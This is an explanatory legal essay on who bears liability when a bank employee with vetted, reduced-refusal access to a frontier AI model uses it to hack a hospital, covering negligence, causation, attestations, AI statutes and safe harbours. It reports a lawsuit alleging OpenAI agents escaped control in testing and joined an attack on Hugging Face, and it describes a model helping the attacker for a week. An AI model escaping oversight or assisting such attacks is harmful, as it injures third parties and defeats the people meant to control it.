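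The hospital can also claim that the bank was negligent in hiring or supervising Daniel. This claim doesn't depend on whether he acted within the scope of his job. The hospital would have to show that the bank knew, or should have known, that he posed this kind of danger, and that the bank's carelessness helped cause the harm. Suppose the bank attested that it ran background checks but skipped Daniel's, which would have revealed a conviction for hacking. The attestation would be strong evidence against the bank, because it shows that the bank knew the check mattered. If Daniel had no record, skipping the check would have made no difference.

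The new monitoring systems send detailed alerts to the customer and keep the data from the lab. This protects the customer's secrets, but it also makes supervision claims easier to prove. If the bank got three alerts about Daniel and nobody opened them, the hospital could argue that the bank had the information it needed to stop him.

The kind of loss also matters. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income they lost because of a nearby gas leak that hadn't damaged their property. A negligence claim for the hospital's lost income could face the same objection, although the hospital might argue that Daniel damaged its systems or data. The objection would not apply to the injured patient's claim.

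### Could the hospital hold the lab liable?

Someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk can be liable for the crash. This is called negligent entrustment, and the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, extends it to people who supply something dangerous through a third person. A lab that gives Daniel access through his employer is in a similar position.

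The comparison has two weaknesses. The rule applies only if the lab knew, or had reason to know, that Daniel was likely to misuse the model, and to the lab he was just an account on an approved team. The rule also concerns physical objects and physical harm, so it may not cover access to a model over the internet. An ordinary negligence claim would avoid the question of physical objects, but the hospital would still have to show that the lab owed it a duty of care.

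American law generally doesn't require people to protect others from criminals unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or helped create the danger. The hospital would argue that the lab helped create the danger by switching off refusals that would have stopped Daniel. The lab would reply that it supplied a lawful tool for lawful work and that the bank decided who could use it. Both descriptions are accurate, so a court could decide either way on whether the lab owed the hospital a duty.

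The lab would also argue that Daniel's crime broke the chain of causation, making him alone responsible. A deliberate crime often does, but under the *Restatement* it doesn't if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger the keys to a house can't escape liability by arguing that the stranger chose to burgle it.

The labs would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, since both have publicly warned of it. But knowing that some users will cause harm doesn't prove that a company was careless, since even a careful knife manufacturer knows that some of its customers will.

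Causation may be the lab's better defence. Daniel is a professional who might have written the exploit himself or used an unrestricted model elsewhere. If he would have broken in just as quickly without special access, the lab hardly contributed to the damage by granting it. A record of his conversation with the model could settle this, but under zero data retention the bank may be the only party that has one.

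If the hospital got past these obstacles, the lab could have to pay far more than its share of the losses. In California, a victim can generally collect all of its economic losses from any defendant who is at fault, and that defendant can then try to recover the others' shares from them. A lab that was 10% at fault could therefore owe the full $30 million if the bank was not liable and Daniel had no money.

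Courts may soon decide some of these questions in cases about ordinary ChatGPT users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and Action News Jax reported that the complaint refers to two shootings. Its ten claims include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes another case, in which a California plaintiff alleges negligence, defective design and failure to warn after a user's alleged stalking.

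Neither case involves an employer who vouched for the user. A ruling that a user's crime breaks the causal chain would still help a lab if Daniel's victims sued it. A ruling against OpenAI would be less useful to the hospital, because a court could sharply distinguish a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a disturbed user from a security tool used by professionals.

### The cloud company

If Daniel used the model through Amazon, the hospital might sue Amazon too. Amazon didn't approve Daniel or decide that his team should get fewer refusals, so the case would be weak if Amazon only carried his requests. It would be stronger if Amazon ran the monitoring and ignored a clear warning.

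Buying access through a cloud provider can also change which contract applies. A customer that uses OpenAI's programme through Amazon Bedrock gets a separate version of the services agreement. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for cloud marketplaces, so the bank can't assume that Anthropic will cover a failure in Amazon's part of the service. The bank needs to read both companies' terms before an incident, because each might expect the other to be liable for the same mistake.

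### Does relying on an attestation show care?

If the lab accepted the bank's false statement about background checks without asking for proof, it could defend this as reasonable. It asked the right question, the bank was in the best position to answer, and the bank could lose its access for lying. People routinely rely on written statements from reputable companies. Under certain conditions, American banking rules even protect a bank that relies on another institution's identity checks.

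The hospital could use the same document against the lab. By asking about background checks, the lab showed that it considered unchecked testers dangerous. It also knew that the bank wanted access and so had a reason to give whatever answer would get it. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information to verify their use of its services, so it could have asked for the date of Daniel's check.

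Following its competitors' practice wouldn't fully protect the lab, because a court can find an entire industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios that could have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them.

Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose confirming the dates of thirty background checks would cost the lab $1,500. If it reduced the chance of a $30 million attack by one in 10,000, it would prevent $3,000 of expected damage, so skipping it would be careless. If it reduced the chance by only one in 50,000, it would prevent $600, and skipping it would be reasonable. Nobody has the data to tell which reduction is more realistic.

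The attestation is better evidence of the lab's care when the lab first approves the bank than two years later, after staff have changed and warnings have arrived. It is also evidence only of the facts it covers. If Daniel typed the hospital's address into his prompts for a week, a statement that he passed a background check wouldn't explain why the model kept helping him. The hospital's best case against the lab may therefore rest on the model's answers to Daniel rather than on the lab's decision to trust his employer.

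That argument depends on what the lab could see. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the lab's staff wouldn't normally see the hospital's name. The hospital could argue that a lab shouldn't escape liability by designing a system that hides such information from it. The lab could answer that its customers had good reasons to want privacy and that its automated filters still examined every request.

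### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's own agents took part over two and a half days. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

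Bonta argues that OpenAI had plenty of warning. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also alleges that the company failed to monitor its experiments properly. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

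The hospital's lawyers could also use the argument about warnings. If a lab had already seen ten approved testers attack outsiders, it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen what Daniel did. OpenAI's response would also help the hospital, because labs can foresee a danger they have all identified.

But the suit concerns OpenAI's own agents in its own tests, so no customer vouched for a user, and no human criminal made a decision that might have broken the causal chain. Bonta also relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that the public shares. Neither requires the state to prove the negligence claim that the hospital would bring. The state seeks court orders, restitution, surrendered profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A victory could change how OpenAI runs its tests, but it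 would not decide who pays for Daniel's attack.

### Do the AI laws apply to the bank?

Several laws address advanced AI, but they mostly put duties on developers. The table shows what each could add after an attack like Daniel's. The European laws would matter if the attack had a sufficient connection to the EU, for example if the hospital were in Lyon.

| Law | Main duties fall on | Possible effect after the attack | Duty on the bank to vet Daniel |
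|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of AI models; users of high-risk systems | A fine for the lab if it managed serious risks badly | None specifically |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and some other suppliers | Compensation for an injured patient | None |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A penalty if the lab broke its published safety framework | None |
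| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A fine for failing to report a qualifying incident | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Closer scrutiny of the lab by independent auditors | None |

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's code of practice includes cyberattacks among those risks and gives limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard, so a regulator could ask whether a lab's vetting works. The bank counts as a "deployer", a business that uses AI under its own authority, but the Act's main duties for deployers cover high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit, not penetration testing.

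The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Member states apply it through their national laws to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A model already available by then, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, would normally remain under the 1985 directive, unless a later change was substantial enough to count as a new product.

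The directive compensates only natural persons, so it would help the injured patient in Lyon but not the hospital. The patient would have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The lab has a good argument that it wasn't, because a model that writes exploits for approved testers is doing what it was designed to do. The patient might answer that a safe version would have checked whether Daniel had permission to attack the hospital. If the model was defective, the lab couldn't use Daniel's crime to reduce its liability to the patient, or exclude that liability by contract.

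SB 53 would probably have little bearing on Daniel's case. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and Daniel was directing the model. California's attorney general enforces the law, so the hospital couldn't sue under it.

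New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If a lab's framework describes vetted access as a safeguard, an auditor would have reason to ask how the lab knows that its customers vet their staff.

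### Export penalties without intent

An employer's honest mistake can lead to penalties under export law. Suppose the licence requirement of June 2026 were still in force, and the bank mistakenly told Anthropic that a Canadian red-team member on a work visa was a US citizen. If using the model counted as an export, which is disputed, Anthropic could have broken the rules without knowing it.

The Commerce Department can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving intent or knowledge. The statutory maximum is $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Criminal penalties, which can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison, require a wilful violation. The bank could face penalties too if it gave the tester access or helped cause the violation.

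Good faith still affects the size of a civil penalty, because the department considers a company's compliance programme and whether it reported its own violation. Written evidence is therefore valuable. During the June suspension, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to record when they had cut off access and which model they used instead, and to check whether a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model.

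Anthropic's terms forbid customers from giving access to anyone the law excludes, but a private contract can't transfer a government penalty to the customer. Breaching this export clause doesn't by itself trigger the customer's indemnity, although the same conduct might breach another clause that does. Anthropic would have to pay the penalty and then argue with the customer about reimbursement.

### Safe harbour or lasting responsibility?

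A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one for AI in the RISE Act, a bill she introduced in June 2025. If developers publish certain information about their models, the bill would protect them from some lawsuits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. It would not protect a developer that acted recklessly.

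The bill leaves responsibility with a trained person who understands the job. That reasoning would also suit vouching, although the bill wasn't written for someone like Daniel, who made no error and served no client. A similar rule for trusted access could protect a lab from liability if it had checked the bank, obtained its attestations and responded to warnings.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would instead treat AI systems as products. It would let people sue developers over defective designs and restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability. The hospital could still sue the lab, no matter how carefully the bank had filled in its application.

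Labs have a fair argument for protection from liability. If they were liable for harm done by any approved user, they might admit only large companies that could afford to reimburse them, much as correspondent banks withdrew from small island countries. With a clear list of conditions for protection, labs would also know in advance how much checking is enough, instead of having a jury decide after something had gone wrong.

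The danger is that a lab would do only what the list required. If better monitoring cost $1 million a year and prevented one $30 million attack every ten years, on average, it would be worth having because it would prevent $3 million of expected damage a year. But a lab fully protected from liability would save $1 million a year by going without it.

Keeping the lab liable doesn't solve this problem if the lab can recover the money from its customer. A lab with an uncapped indemnity from a wealthy bank has much the same financial incentives as it would under a safe harbour. The threat of liability would influence the lab's behaviour only if the lab had to bear part of any judgment itself, say the first 10%. Small testing firms pose a different problem, because the lab can't recover much from them whatever they sign. The lab could require them to carry insurance, which would give the insurer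 a reason to ask how they choose their staff.

A narrower safe harbour would depend on what each company can know. It would protect a lab from hidden falsehoods about a user, such as a background check that the bank invented, unless the lab had reason to doubt them, but it would not cover how the lab handled the user's requests. If the bank had lied about Daniel's record, the lab would not be liable for believing it, but would still have to explain why its model spent a week helping a bank's red team attack a hospital.
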